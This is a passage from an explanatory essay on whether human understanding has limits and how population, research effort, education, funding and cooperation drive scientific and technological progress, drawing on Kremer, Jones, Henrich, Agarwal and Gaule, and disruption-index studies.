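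The example also shows how well a tool can help, because anyone can look at the shape once a computer has drawn it. But people need the right concepts as well as the right answer, and more computing power does not automatically supply them. Rees imagines an immensely powerful computer that could calculate the motion of every atom in a breaking wave. Its output would not give scientists the understanding they want of why waves break. Mathematicians who study waves ignore the atoms and treat water as continuous, using concepts such as viscosity and turbulence.

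A person with unlimited paper and time could work through by hand a program that emulates an alien physicist. The alien's theory would appear on the paper, and the person might not understand any of it. The philosopher John Searle made a similar point with his "Chinese room", in which someone who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following instructions. Deutsch himself distinguishes computing from explaining, since he thinks that explanations come from creative guesses. The fact that brains can compute anything is therefore not enough to show that people can understand anything.

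Another objection is that no brain is strictly a universal computer. In theory, a universal computer has unlimited memory, whereas a person can hold only about four chunks of information in working memory, follows one line of thought at a time and dies after some decades. Deutsch accepts that some computations could not be finished in the age of the universe. On the other limits, he replies that people can add as much memory and speed as they need, as they have done since the invention of writing.

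Paper adds memory for calculation, but it is less clear whether it adds understanding. Mathematical proof is a good test. Euclid proved that there are infinitely many prime numbers. Multiplying together all the primes on any finite list and adding one gives a number that leaves a remainder of one when divided by any of them. Its prime factors must therefore be missing from the list. A reader could check each of these steps and accept the conclusion without seeing why the proof works. Someone who understands the idea sees that the proof depends on the added one, and may be able to adapt the method. For instance, multiplying the product by four and subtracting one leads to a proof that infinitely many primes are one less than a multiple of four.

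Euclid's idea is small enough for most people to hold in mind. If a proof had a million lines and nobody could shorten it, a reader checking one line a minute, eight hours a day, would need almost six years. By the end, the reader would have good reason to believe the theorem but would have forgotten most of the proof. All the lines would be on paper, but the reader could think about only a few at once.

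Mathematicians cope with long proofs by chunking. They turn a stretch of argument into a lemma, a minor result they can prove once and then use as a single step, and they group the lemmas into a few main stages. Someone who remembers the stages can look up the rest. Chunking works only if the proof divides into parts that people can use without thinking about what is inside them. Halford's interactions did not divide in that way, and thirty academics failed when there were five variables. If a true theory depended on twenty things that people had to consider together, they might use it to make accurate predictions and never see why it was true. Deutsch has to hold that no explanation is like this, or that technology could increase how much a person considers at once, and nobody has shown either.

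### Notebooks and colleagues

The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in 1998 that tools can be part of a mind, a claim known as the extended mind thesis. They imagined a man called Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes what he needs to know in a notebook he always carries. When Otto wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address, much as other people would remember it. Clark and Chalmers concluded that the notebook is part of Otto's memory and that he believed the museum was at that address even before he looked. Boudry and colleagues regard the thesis as radical, and note that one can reject it and still agree that notebooks increase what people can do.

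If the thesis is true, the million-line proof could be part of its reader's mind, but the reader still couldn't see how the lines fit together. Otto's notebook works well as a memory because he needs one address at a time, whereas understanding a proof requires thinking about several of its parts at once.

Colleagues can do more than a notebook because they understand the information they hold. In September 2015 the two LIGO detectors in the United States recorded a gravitational wave, a ripple in space-time, from a pair of merging black holes. Each detector uses laser light to compare the lengths of two arms, each four kilometres long, and the wave changed those lengths by far less than the width of a proton. Some members of the collaboration knew how to keep the detectors' mirrors still. Others used general relativity to calculate what signal merging black holes should produce, or worked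 out how often random noise would resemble it. As with the Higgs boson, the members together understood every detail, though probably no single person did.

Dennett calls this "distributed comprehension". He thinks people insist on locating understanding in individuals because they admire the lone genius. Each specialist treats the others' results as chunks, which saves a great deal of thought but requires trust, because the person who looks after the mirrors may be unable to spot a mistake in the calculation of the signal.

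Still, each member of the LIGO team could understand the experiment's central idea, that a passing wave stretches one arm while it shortens the other. Only the details were too much for one person. The discovery is good evidence that people can divide details among themselves, but weaker evidence that they could do the same with a central idea too large for any of them. A group that had such an idea might still be able to check it in pieces and build machines with it.

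### Getting used to quantum mechanics

Quantum mechanics is the best example of a theory that people use with great accuracy but find very hard to picture. Richard Feynman, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on it, said that "nobody understands quantum mechanics". The theory predicts only the probabilities of experimental results, and it calculates them in an unfamiliar way. It assigns each possible route to a result a complex number called an "amplitude", adds the amplitudes, and squares the size of the total to get the probability.

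Suppose a particle can reach a detector by two routes, each with an amplitude of ½. If one route is blocked, the probability that the particle arrives is (½)², or a quarter. If both routes are open, physicists add the amplitudes before squaring them, and (½ + ½)² is 1, so the particle always arrives. Adding the two probabilities, as common sense suggests, would give only a half. A small change in the length of one route can turn its amplitude into −½, which makes the total zero. The particle then never arrives, although it could have done so by either route alone. Physicists call this interference, and experiments confirm it.

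In Scientific American's *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?*, the journalist John Horgan takes quantum mechanics as a sign that science is already reaching the limits of the mind. He writes that physicists accepted the theory because it works, not because it makes sense. Deutsch thinks it makes perfect sense if every possible outcome happens in some universe. Horgan answers that very few other physicists find this explanation compelling. In Physics Today, the reviewer of Deutsch's 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity* complains that Deutsch does not do justice to the alternatives.

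Physicists do not agree on what kind of mathematical object represents a quantum state. Most use vectors in an abstract space, while some use Wigner functions, which resemble ordinary probabilities except that they can be negative. Both give the same predictions. Horgan is right that physicists still have no agreed picture of the quantum world after nearly a century of success with the theory. But they get better at using the theory with training.

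Boudry and colleagues describe how this happens. A beginner has to trust the mathematics and calculate carefully to get even trivial results. An expert can often tell that a conclusion is wrong before finding the mistake, and can make a quick, rough estimate of an answer. Metaphors help students develop this intuition. "Superposition" suggests stacked states, and "entanglement" suggests tangled ropes. Teachers present the atom as a small solar system, show where that picture fails, and use the failure to introduce a better one. The solar system was itself once a strange idea, and Newton made orbits easier to grasp by imagining a cannonball fired from a mountaintop.

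Some comparisons explain an idea as well as illustrate it. Boudry and colleagues point out that Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, which says that a particle cannot have both an exact position and an exact momentum, follows from a fact about all waves. A very short sound, such as a click, has no definite pitch, because a sound wave has to repeat for a while to have one. In the same way, a wave confined to a small region has no definite wavelength. In quantum mechanics, a particle's momentum depends on its wavelength, so a particle confined to a small region has no definite momentum. A student who understands sound waves already has most of what is needed to understand the principle.

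So imaginative understanding can grow, though slowly and perhaps never completely, which fits a soft limit better than a hard one. Theories can become familiar in different ways. Quantum mechanics, for example, has useful similarities to the waves and vectors that physicists already knew. Familiarity is useful for research as well as comforting. Boudry and colleagues call trained intuition vital for exploring physics beyond the textbook examples that can be solved completely. If nobody could get a feel for a theory, researchers could still calculate with it, but they would have little idea which calculations were worth doing.

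## Does a civilisation with more minds make more progress?

The argument from quantity assumes that more people make more discoveries. But more people also have to share the same land, so population growth might instead leave everyone poorer, with less time to invent. Economists have modelled both effects. Economists and anthropologists have also looked for evidence in estimates of world population going back a million years, the tools of island peoples and laboratory experiments.

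### Why ideas are different from land

Romer (1989), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, called technology a "nonrival" good, meaning that one person's use of an idea leaves no less of it for others. Jones (2022), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, gives the example of an office spreadsheet. A firm that wants to give each of a million workers a computer needs a million computers, but somebody has to write the spreadsheet program only once. How much each person can earn therefore depends on the total number of ideas, not the number per person.

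Suppose one person in a million has a useful idea each year. A country of one million people gets one idea a year. A country of a hundred million gets a hundred, and every inhabitant can use all of them. Land works differently, because a hundred times as many people need a hundred times as much of it to be equally well off.

### Kremer's model

*Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993) combines nonrivalry with Thomas Malthus's older idea that when people have more than enough to live on, their numbers grow until income falls back to where it was. On this view, for most of history better technology increased the population but not average income.

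In the model, output depends on technology *A* and population *p*, while the amount of land stays fixed. If land's share of output is a third, which Kremer considers a generous estimate, output is *A* × *p*^(2/3) and income per person is *A* ÷ *p*^(1/3). Doubling the population without improving technology therefore cuts income per person by about a fifth. Under Malthus's assumption, income per person stays at a fixed level in the long run, so *p*^(1/3) has to rise in proportion to *A*, and *p* in proportion to *A*³. A 1% improvement in technology therefore supports about 3% more people.

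Kremer next assumes that each person has the same small chance of inventing something, however many other people there are. The growth rate of technology is then *k* × *p*, where *p* is the population and *k* measures how inventive one person is. Population grows three times as fast as technology, at a rate of 3*k* × *p*, so its growth rate is proportional to its size.

This is much faster than exponential growth. Bacteria with unlimited food double in number at regular intervals, but in Kremer's model each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes 1,000 years, the next takes 500 and the one after that 250, and the population becomes infinite within 2,000 years. In 1960 three electrical engineers fitted a similar curve to world population and announced, presumably as a joke, that the population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026.

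### A million years of population growth

Kremer tested the model on estimates of world population from one million BC to 1990. The population's growth rate rose with its size, which would not have happened if technology had advanced at a pace unrelated to the number of people. Each additional billion people was associated with about 0.52 percentage points more growth a year. For 1700, when 610 million people were alive, this relationship gives a growth rate of 0.32%, compared with a historical estimate of 0.33%. For 1900, when there were 1.6 billion, it gives 0.85%, compared with an estimate of 0.83%.

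The figures for the earliest dates are little more than informed guesses. But Kremer points out that random errors would tend to hide the pattern. If an estimate for some date is too low, the growth that follows looks too fast, so small populations seem to grow quickly.

A more serious worry is that something else that accelerated over this period might explain the pattern. Each invention might make the next one easier, regardless of how many people there are. Kremer calculates that for this explanation to match the record, a doubling of technology would have to speed up progress about eightfold. Technology roughly doubled in the decades after the Second World War, but progress did not speed up nearly that much. He concedes that inventions could have had this effect until recently and then stopped, but thinks it simpler to suppose that research needs people.

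The simple model fails after about 1960, when population growth peaked at 2% a year and began to fall. Kremer argues that technology eventually improved faster than people could multiply, so incomes rose and richer families chose to have fewer children. From then on, population growth no longer measured technological growth, so we can learn little about the present from this test.

### Five regions after the ice age

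Kremer's second test was a natural experiment. When the last ice age ended, about 12,000 years ago, melting ice raised the seas and flooded several land bridges. This almost ended contact between the Old World, the Americas, mainland Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island, a small island near Tasmania. If all five regions began with similar technology and about the same number of people per square kilometre, the largest began with the most people and should have advanced fastest.

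By 1500 the regions ranked in technology in the same order as in size. The Old World had the most advanced technology. The Americas had agriculture, cities and elaborate calendars. Mainland Australians were hunter-gatherers, and the Tasmanians lacked several of their tools. The people of Flinders Island had died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated them. If size made no difference, the four regions that still had people would fall into this order by chance one time in 24. With Flinders Island included, the chance is one in 120.

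Kremer also set inventiveness in the model to match the Old World's population density, then calculated what the model implies for the other regions.

| Region | Land (million km²) | Population around 1500 | People per km² | Model's figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 83.98 | 407 million | 4.85 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38.43 | 14 million | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.69 | 200,000 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
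| Tasmania | 0.068 | 1,200–5,000 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |

The model is about right for Australia and Tasmania, where it implies almost no growth in 11,500 years. For the Americas, it predicts only about a sixth of the actual density. Kremer thinks this may be due to poor estimates of the starting population or differences in land quality.

Comparing regions by land area makes the direction of cause and effect clear, because better technology can increase a region's population but not its land area. But Eurasia had both more inventors and more wild plants and animals that people could domesticate than Australia did, and five regions are too few to tell how much each advantage contributed to its lead.

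### The idea production function

If the growth rate of technology were proportional to the number of people looking for ideas, it should have climbed steeply during the twentieth century, as research expanded. It did not. In the 1990s Jones proposed a more general equation, and a version of it is now the usual idea production function:

*g* = *θ* × *S*^*λ* × *A*^(−*β*)

Here *g* is the growth rate of ideas, *S* is research effort, *A* is the stock of ideas already found and *θ* is a constant. The exponent *λ* (lambda) allows for duplicated work. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the growth rate if *λ* is 1, but multiplies it by only 1.4 if *λ* is 0.5, perhaps because many researchers chase the same discovery. The exponent *β* (beta) measures how much harder each advance makes the next. If *β* is 1, doubling the stock of ideas halves the growth rate that the same researchers produce.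 Kremer's simple model is the special case in which *λ* is 1, *β* is 0 and everyone counts as a researcher.

A positive *β* describes a soft limit, because a fixed number of researchers achieves slower and slower growth. To keep *g* constant, *S*^*λ* must grow exactly as fast as *A*^*β*. If research effort grows at a rate *n*, then *S*^*λ* grows at *λn*. The stock of ideas grows at *g*, so *A*^*β* grows at *βg*. Setting the two equal gives the long-run result:

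*g* = *λn* ÷ *β*

Growth moves towards this rate. When growth is faster than this, the difficulty of finding new ideas rises faster than the number of researchers, so growth slows. When growth is slower, the number of researchers rises faster than the difficulty, so growth speeds up.

If *λ* = 1, *β* = 3.1 and *n* = 4% a year, which are close to estimates for the modern United States, the long-run growth rate is 4 ÷ 3.1, or about 1.3% a year. At that rate the stock of ideas doubles in about 54 years, and research effort has to grow to about 8.6 times its starting level in that time.

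### What twice as many researchers would add

Having more researchers gives a civilisation more technology in the long run but not faster growth, because the long-run growth rate depends on how fast research effort grows, not on its size. Suppose two isolated civilisations both match the running example, except that one always has twice as many researchers as the other. Both grow at 1.3% a year. Along the long-run path the stock of ideas is proportional to *S*^(*λ*/*β*), so the larger civilisation always has 2^(1/3.1), or 1.25, times as much technology, which puts it about 17 years ahead.

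In this model, if the smaller civilisation suddenly doubled its researchers, its growth rate would jump from 1.3% to 2.6%. Growth would then slow, because the researchers would find the easier ideas sooner and be left with harder ones. By a formula in Jones's review, half of the extra growth would be gone after about ten years. Growth would eventually return to 1.3%, but the civilisation would remain the same 17 years ahead of where it would otherwise have been.

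Research effort can also grow much faster than population if a larger share of people become researchers. American income per person has grown 2% a year since 1950, and Jones estimates that population growth accounts for only about 0.3 percentage points of that. Most of the rest came from better education, a larger share of people in research and a better match between people and jobs.

### Where the 3.1 comes from

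*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) measures American research effort by dividing spending on research and similar work by the wages of highly educated workers. This gives the number of researchers the money could have hired. By this measure, effort grew 23-fold between the 1930s and the early 2000s, or about 4.3% a year. The paper measures the growth of ideas by the growth of total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital do not account for. This grew by about 1.5% a year.

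Dividing 4.3 by 1.5 gives a *β* of about 2.9. Bloom and colleagues get 3.4 because they start from the fall in research productivity, which reflects both slower growth and rising effort. Jones rounds the value to 3. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) gives the ratio *λ*/*β* from this line of work as about 0.32, which makes *β* 3.1 if *λ* is 1. With research effort growing at 4% a year, any value between 3 and 3.4 gives long-run growth of about 1.2% to 1.3%, so the choice makes little difference to the running example.

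The data give a much more precise estimate of the ratio than of either exponent. If *λ* were 0.5 and *β* 1.55, the long-run growth rate would be the same. Erdil and colleagues cite a review of many estimates that found fairly strong signs of duplicated effort, so *λ* may well be below 1. *β* also varies greatly between fields. Bloom and colleagues estimate it at 0.2 for computer chips and 4 to 8 for corn yields.

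Even deciding what counts as research effort is hard. Bloom and colleagues considered studying the falling price of light, but could not tell which research to include, because work on electric generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs had all contributed. Better instruments and computers may also account for some of the progress that the equation attributes to researchers. Erdil and colleagues report that in many practical cases, adding a measure of research effort does not significantly improve the equation's fit. In those cases, the data alone do not rule out a *λ* of zero, which would mean that research effort makes no difference. The reason is probably poor measurement, since finding new ideas takes research, but it leaves the equation's general form better supported than the estimates of its parameters.

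The running example also fits badly with Kremer's account of the distant past. In his model, technology rises with the cube root of population. If *β* were 3.1, the difficulty of finding ideas would rise with *p*^(3.1/3), which is almost exactly *p*. This would cancel the benefit of having more inventors, and population growth would not have accelerated. Kremer estimated a *λ* of 1.2 and a *β* of only 0.6 when he tried to fit both ancient and modern growth, but he used population growth, at 1% a year, where Bloom and colleagues use the much faster growth of research effort. With a *β* of 3.1, population growth would still have accelerated somewhat if land's share of output was much smaller than a third. Otherwise, ideas must have been easier to build on in the past than they are now. The value of 3.1 is best treated as a description of modern research.

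### Tasmania

Anthropologists have looked for an effect of population size in much smaller societies, and Tasmania is their most famous case. When Europeans arrived, its few thousand people had no boomerangs, spear-throwers or stone tools with handles, all of which mainland Australians used. Archaeologists have found that the Tasmanians once made bone tools and later stopped.

In 2004 the anthropologist Joseph Henrich proposed that the Tasmanians lost skills because there were too few of them. In Henrich's model, every learner tries to copy the best toolmaker. Most copies are worse than the original, but a few are better by luck or insight, and the best of them becomes the model for the next generation. The more learners there are, the more likely it is that at least one of them will surpass the teacher. If the results of copying follow a certain lopsided bell curve, the best toolmaker's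 skill changes in each generation by an average of

−*a* + *b* × (ln *N* + 0.58)

where *N* is the number of learners, ln is the natural logarithm, *a* reflects how much skill a typical copy loses and *b* how much copies vary. Take an invented case in which *a* is 8 and *b* is 1. With 4,000 learners, skill rises by about 0.9 in each generation. With 1,000 it falls by about 0.5. The break-even point is roughly 1,700. When the sea separated Tasmania from the mainland, on this account, it left a group too small to maintain its most difficult skills.

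Critics dispute both the model and the facts. *Cultural complexity and complexity evolution* (2020) calls the model the "treadmill model" and objects that it works only by assuming implausibly high levels of skill. The paper concludes that all the data on hunter-gatherers' tools instead support the risk hypothesis, on which people make more elaborate tools where failing to get food would be more dangerous. Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes (2014), in *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture*, show that the effect of population in such models depends on how one defines complexity. The effect is much weaker under the social scientist Herbert Simon's definition, which concerns how a thing's parts depend on one another.

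*Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* cites a review of the archaeology that found no general decline in Tasmanian technology. The Tasmanians gave up simple bone tools, but they made stone tools, clothes and canoes that were more complex. Kremer himself mentions that they probably invented a crude boat about 4,000 years ago, long after their isolation began. Researchers disagree about what happened in Tasmania, and a single island would be weak evidence even if they agreed.

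### Tools on other islands

The anthropologists Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd looked for the same effect across ten fishing and farming peoples of the Pacific. Their 2010 paper, *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania*, counts the types of fishing tool each people had at the time of early European contact and the working parts in each tool. A stick for prying clams off a reef has one part, and a bamboo crab trap with a baited lever has sixteen. Islands with smaller populations had fewer and simpler tools. Two earlier studies had found no such link, but they used peoples on continents, who could learn from neighbours that the researchers had no way to count. It is easier to tell who belongs to a population on an island, because the sea separates it from its neighbours.

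Read (2012), in *Population Size Does Not Predict Artifact Complexity*, analysed data from Tasmania, the Arctic and the same Pacific fishing peoples and reached the opposite conclusion. The Pacific data cover only ten groups, one of which, Hawaii, had 275,000 people, so the result can easily depend on the method of analysis.

*Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* supports Kline and Boyd with a larger sample of 40 small societies of farmers and herders. Differences in population accounted for 27% of the variation in the number of tools and 39% in the total number of parts. The risk of running out of food, which critics of Henrich's model emphasise, explained no more of the variation once the study took population into account. Population may therefore matter more among food producers, and risk among hunter-gatherers.

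Neither result settles whether population or tools came first. A people with better fishing tackle can feed more children, so tools might explain population rather than the reverse. Kremer's model includes this effect because it uses Malthus's assumption, which makes population depend on technology. He avoided the problem by ranking regions by land area, but the studies that compare tools directly with population do not avoid it.

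### Experiments on group size

In an experiment, researchers can set the size of each group, which removes the doubt about cause and effect. Maxime Derex and colleagues had people play a computer game in which they made a simple tool and a complicated one that took more steps, and could learn from others in their group. Larger groups were better at keeping the complicated tool. *Complexity and technological evolution* points out that this shows only that larger groups preserve a technology better, because the participants did not make the tool more complex over time. Michael Muthukrishna and colleagues had chains of people learn difficult skills such as tying knots, and those who could learn from several predecessors did better than those with only one.

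*Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* reports an experiment in which larger groups did not make more progress. Participants made paper planes after seeing those of one, two or four people from the previous generation of participants. Those who saw more planes had access to better ones, but the planes flew further over the generations only when each participant saw the work of a single predecessor. People who practised alone improved by about as much. An exploratory analysis suggested that several planes were too much for participants' working memory, so they could not pick out the features worth copying. If so, the limits of working memory also restrict how much a person can learn from many others.

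The results may differ because the experiments used different tasks. Anyone can improve a paper plane by folding and throwing, so a beginner loses little by ignoring other people. Few beginners would work out a difficult knot by themselves, and having several teachers gives them more chances to see each step done properly. Modern science is more like the knot, since nobody rediscovers calculus by trial and error. Scientists also have textbooks, which the participants in these experiments lacked, and textbook writers have already chosen what is worth copying.

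Progress can depend on how people are connected as well as on how many there are. In a later experiment by Derex and Boyd, groups made discoveries by combining ingredients, and the best results required combining products from separate lines of work. When all the members could see one another's results, they soon copied the most successful person and followed the same line. Groups with only partial contact kept several lines going and did better when they eventually combined them. In the idea production function, constant copying lowers *λ*, because a hundred people following the same line discover little more than one person would. Isolation also limits progress, because people cannot combine ideas they have never seen.

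### Populous countries that fell behind

The most populous countries have often not been the most inventive, and this is the clearest historical objection to any link between population and progress. The Industrial Revolution began in Europe, although by the estimates Kremer uses, all of Europe had 140 million people in 1750, while China had 225 million and India had 175 million.

Part of the answer is that ideas cross borders. Kremer remarks that Belgium is rich because it can use technology from everywhere, not because Belgians invented much of it. Europeans also benefited from Chinese inventions such as paper and gunpowder, so Europe's technology in 1750 was the work of far more people than its own 140 million inhabitants and their ancestors. This explains how a smaller population can keep up with a larger one, but not why it would pull ahead.

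Kremer also suggests that poverty makes people less inventive. In his model, doubling a population without improving its technology cuts income per person by about a fifth. If each person's chance of inventing something rose with the cube of income, that loss of income would halve the chance, and twice as many people would produce no more inventions than before. If the chance depended even more strongly on income, adding people would slow progress. Kremer thinks inventiveness is unlikely to be that sensitive to income, but he accepts that political and economic institutions can matter more than population in comparisons between countries or over only a few centuries. He expects institutional differences to average out over much longer periods.

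That makes his theory hard to test against any one country, because a populous country that stagnates may have had bad institutions. It also makes the theory a poor guide to the next hundred years, which is too short a time for such differences to average out. Another reason to expect exceptions is that the idea production function depends on research effort, not population. In Romer's original model, growth depends on human capital, meaning people's knowledge and skills, and a large population is not enough to produce growth. A country of 200 million in which one person in 10,000 works on new ideas has 20,000 researchers, while a country of 10 million in which one person in 100 does so has 100,000.

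## How much do education, resources and cooperation matter?

A country can do more research with the same population if more of its talented children become researchers, if researchers have more money and equipment, or if they learn more from one another. Comparing rich and poor countries does not show how much each of these matters, because rich countries tend to have good schools, well-equipped laboratories and close contact with scientists abroad all at once. Economists have therefore looked for people who had similar ability but different opportunities, and for wars and funding rules that changed one input much more than the others.

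### Talent that goes unused

The economist Alex Bell and colleagues combined American tax and patent records to find out who becomes an inventor. *Invisible Geniuses* (Agarwal and Gaule, 2020) cites their findings that children from the richest 1% of families are ten times as likely to become inventors as children from families with below-median incomes, and that children born in Massachusetts are five times as likely as children born in Alabama. Children who did well in maths tests at about age nine were more likely to become inventors, but test scores explained less than half of the gap between children from rich and poor families. Bell and colleagues calculated that the United States would have about four times as many inventors if women, minorities and children from poorer families invented at the same rate as white men from the richest fifth of families.

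That figure assumes that all these groups would be equally able and keen to invent if they had the same chances. Agarwal and Gaule instead compared people who had already shown similar ability, using 4,710 people who competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad between 1981 and 2000. Up to six teenagers from each country enter this contest, and each can score up to 42 points on six problems. The scores predict later success well. Each extra point went with 2.6% more published papers in mathematics, and gold medallists were fifty times as likely as people with doctorates from top-ten departments to win a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics.

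Among contestants with the same score, those from low-income countries were 16 percentage points less likely to earn a doctorate in mathematics than those from high-income countries. They published 34% fewer papers, and other mathematicians cited their work 56% less. Agarwal and Gaule looked up the medallists' later jobs and found no sign that those from poorer countries had moved into other academic subjects or prominent jobs in industry. Weaker universities at home may have held them back. Some may also have preferred better-paid careers, or trained so hard for the contest that their scores overstated their ability. The data are not enough to tell how much each of these mattered.

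Agarwal and Gaule also estimated how much mathematics the world lost. Contestants from low-income countries made up 11% of the total and published about 34% less than those from high-income countries. The next two income groups made up 23% and 18%, and published about 19% and 8% less. If country of origin had made no difference, the contestants as a whole might have published about 10% more papers, a figure found by multiplying each group's share by its shortfall and adding the results. The same calculation gives 17% more citations.

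These are modest gains, but anyone who reaches the Olympiad has already overcome most of the obstacles that a poor child faces. Many more children never find out that they are good at mathematics. High-income countries have about 15% of the world's people but produced 64% of the gold medallists. If the rest of the world produced them at the same rate per person, there would be more than four times as many. This calculation overstates the loss, because team sizes don't depend on population and India can send no more contestants than Luxembourg. But it also leaves out the talent that rich countries waste, for example among women, who made up only 10% of the contestants in 2018.

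Finding gifted people adds less to research if there are no jobs for them. After the Soviet Union collapsed, many talented Russian mathematicians moved to the United States, and Agarwal and Gaule cite evidence that they displaced some American mathematicians. When the number of jobs is fixed, better candidates improve research but do not increase the number of researchers.

### Scientists and buildings

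From 1933 the Nazi government dismissed Jewish scientists and political opponents from German universities, and in the Second World War Allied bombs destroyed many university buildings. The dismissals and the bombing each affected some departments heavily and others not at all, for reasons that had little to do with how promising their research was. *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (Waldinger, 2016) used these differences to compare the loss of scientists with the loss of buildings.

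He measured the effects in standard deviations, a unit based on how much output usually varies. When a department lost 10% of its scientists, its output fell by 0.2 standard deviations and stayed lower in the long run. Losing 10% of its buildings reduced output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and output later recovered. Losing star scientists reduced output far more than losing other scientists.

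In the short run, a department suffered four times as much from losing a tenth of its people as from losing a tenth of its buildings. The long-run effects probably differ partly because a university can rebuild a laboratory in a few years, whereas a leading physicist who emigrates takes students and future collaborators along. The comparison may not hold for research that depends on a single expensive machine, such as a particle collider, which would produce no collisions if a tenth of its ring were missing.

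### What extra money buys

The effect of research funding is hard to measure because governments give more money to promising subjects, which might have produced more discoveries anyway. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2015), in *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, avoided this problem by using the rules of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for 28% of American medical research in 2008.

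Expert committees, each covering one area of science, rank applications for NIH grants. Separate institutes, most of which cover a disease or a part of the body, then fund the applications assigned to them in order of rank until the money runs out. Suppose the committee on cell signalling gives the same rank to two applications, one about cancer and one about heart disease. If the cancer institute has enough money that year to fund applications at that rank and the heart institute doesn't, cancer research gets extra funding for reasons unrelated to the quality of the science. Azoulay and colleagues compared areas of research that had equally good applications but received different amounts of this extra funding.

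An extra $10 million in grants for a research area led to 2.3 more patents by private companies, or about one for every two or three grants. This net figure allows for the possibility that public money replaces research the companies would have done themselves. Half of the patents concerned diseases other than the one the grant was for, so earlier studies that looked only at the same disease missed about half the benefit. A later analysis of 365,380 NIH grants, summarised by SSTI, an American organisation that promotes innovation, found that only 8.4% led directly to a patent, but about 31% produced research that private companies cited in their patents.

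Patents vary enormously in value, so 2.3 of them might be worth a great deal or very little. The result suggests that American medical researchers could have put more money to good use than they were getting. It is weaker evidence on whether they lacked equipment or colleagues, because grants pay for both.

### Scientists cut off by war

Before 1914, scientists in Europe and America read one another's journals and met at international conferences. The First World War divided them between the Allies and the Central Powers. Journals arrived late or not at all, and after the war Allied scientists boycotted their German and Austrian colleagues. Germany had won more than 40% of the pre-war Nobel Prizes in physics and chemistry, so the Allies had cut themselves off from much of the best work.

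Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, studied the effects of the First World War on science, using papers from 160 leading journals and lists of the world's university professors. The share of citations that went to recent research from the enemy camp fell by about 85%, compared with research from home. Scientists kept citing the enemy's pre-war papers, which suggests that they didn't know about the newer work, rather than that they avoided citing it out of patriotism.

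American biochemists had relied much more on research from the enemy camp than American biologists, who had relied mainly on work done in the United States. After 1914 the biochemists' output fell by about 30% compared with the biologists'. Across all fields, scientists who had relied on the enemy camp also produced less work that earned a Nobel nomination, introduced fewer new scientific terms, such as "isotope" and "superconductor", and introduced fewer terms that later appeared in patents.

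The war disrupted science in many other ways, but Iaria and colleagues found that the result did not depend on chemists, many of whom worked on poison gas, and that scientists who relied on foreign research had not died in greater numbers than others. When the war cut off access to papers, output fell at least twice as much among scientists who had relied on the most-cited 1% of research as among those who had relied on the top 3% or 5%.

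### Large teams and small teams

Scientists also cooperate more than they used to. Between 1955 and 2000 the average number of authors on a science or engineering paper rose from 1.9 to 3.5. Even in mathematics, which rarely requires a laboratory, the share of papers with more than one author rose from 19% to 57%. By 2000 a team's paper in science or engineering received on average 2.1 times as many citations as a paper by one person.

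A paper can earn many citations by opening a new subject or by completing work that others began. To separate the two, researchers use the disruption index, which sorts later papers into three groups. *F* is the number that cite the paper but none of the works in its reference list, *B* is the number that cite both, and *R* is the number that cite only the works in the list. The index is

(*F* − *B*) ÷ (*F* + *B* + *R*)

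If ten later papers cite only the new paper, five cite both and five cite only its references, the score is (10 − 5) ÷ 20, or 0.25. The score is 1 if every later paper cites only the new paper, and −1 if every one cites it together with its references.

Wu, Wang and Evans (2017), in *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It*, applied the index to millions of papers, patents and software projects. They found that single authors were as likely as teams of five to write a highly cited paper, but 72% more likely to write a highly disruptive one. When they compared the same scientists in teams of different sizes, nearly two-thirds of the difference in disruption between small and large teams remained. *Nature* published a version of the paper in 2019, and many people took it as a warning about the growth of large teams.

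Critics think the index misleads because large teams cite more references. Later papers are more likely to cite something on a longer reference list, which lowers the original paper's score regardless of its content. Huang and Xie (2026), in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, removed references at random until teams of every size had lists of similar length. Larger teams then scored higher than small ones. Huang and Xie also proposed a new index, which scores a paper against each of its references separately and takes the average. Large teams scored higher on this index too.

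Lin, Yang and Wu (2026), in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*, replied that the new index classes almost every important paper as disruptive. Their example is a 1995 paper on Bose–Einstein condensation, a state in which very cold atoms behave as a single wave. Another group had just made a condensate from rubidium, and the paper reported one made from sodium that was more than a hundred times larger. The work earned a share of a Nobel Prize, but it built on the rubidium result rather than replacing it. The paper scores −0.55 on the original index and +0.61 on the new one.

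The new index has this problem because obscure references can't produce a negative score. Suppose 100 papers cite a new paper, and only 20 papers cite one of its references. Even if all 20 also cite the new paper, the score against that reference is (80 − 20) ÷ 100, or 0.6. Most reference lists contain many little-known works, which raise the average. When Lin and colleagues compared papers with the same number of references, they also found that large teams were still more likely to write papers among the 5% with the lowest original scores.

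The effect of team size may be too small to matter much. *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2024) reports that, after statistical adjustments, disruption rises with team size, but by only 0.09 standard deviations between 2 authors and 25. *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index* (2025) objects that this analysis counts citations for only five years, and that larger teams score lower over longer periods. Leibel and Bornmann (2025), in *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics*, tested many combinations of reasonable statistical choices and found that larger teams were consistently less disruptive, but doubted that so small a difference had any practical importance.

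So nobody has shown that the growth of teams has made science much more or less original. A civilisation needs people to develop ideas as well as propose them, as the sodium experiment illustrates. The war is better evidence that cooperation matters, because we can see what happened to scientists who lost access to one another's results.

### Do the inputs multiply?

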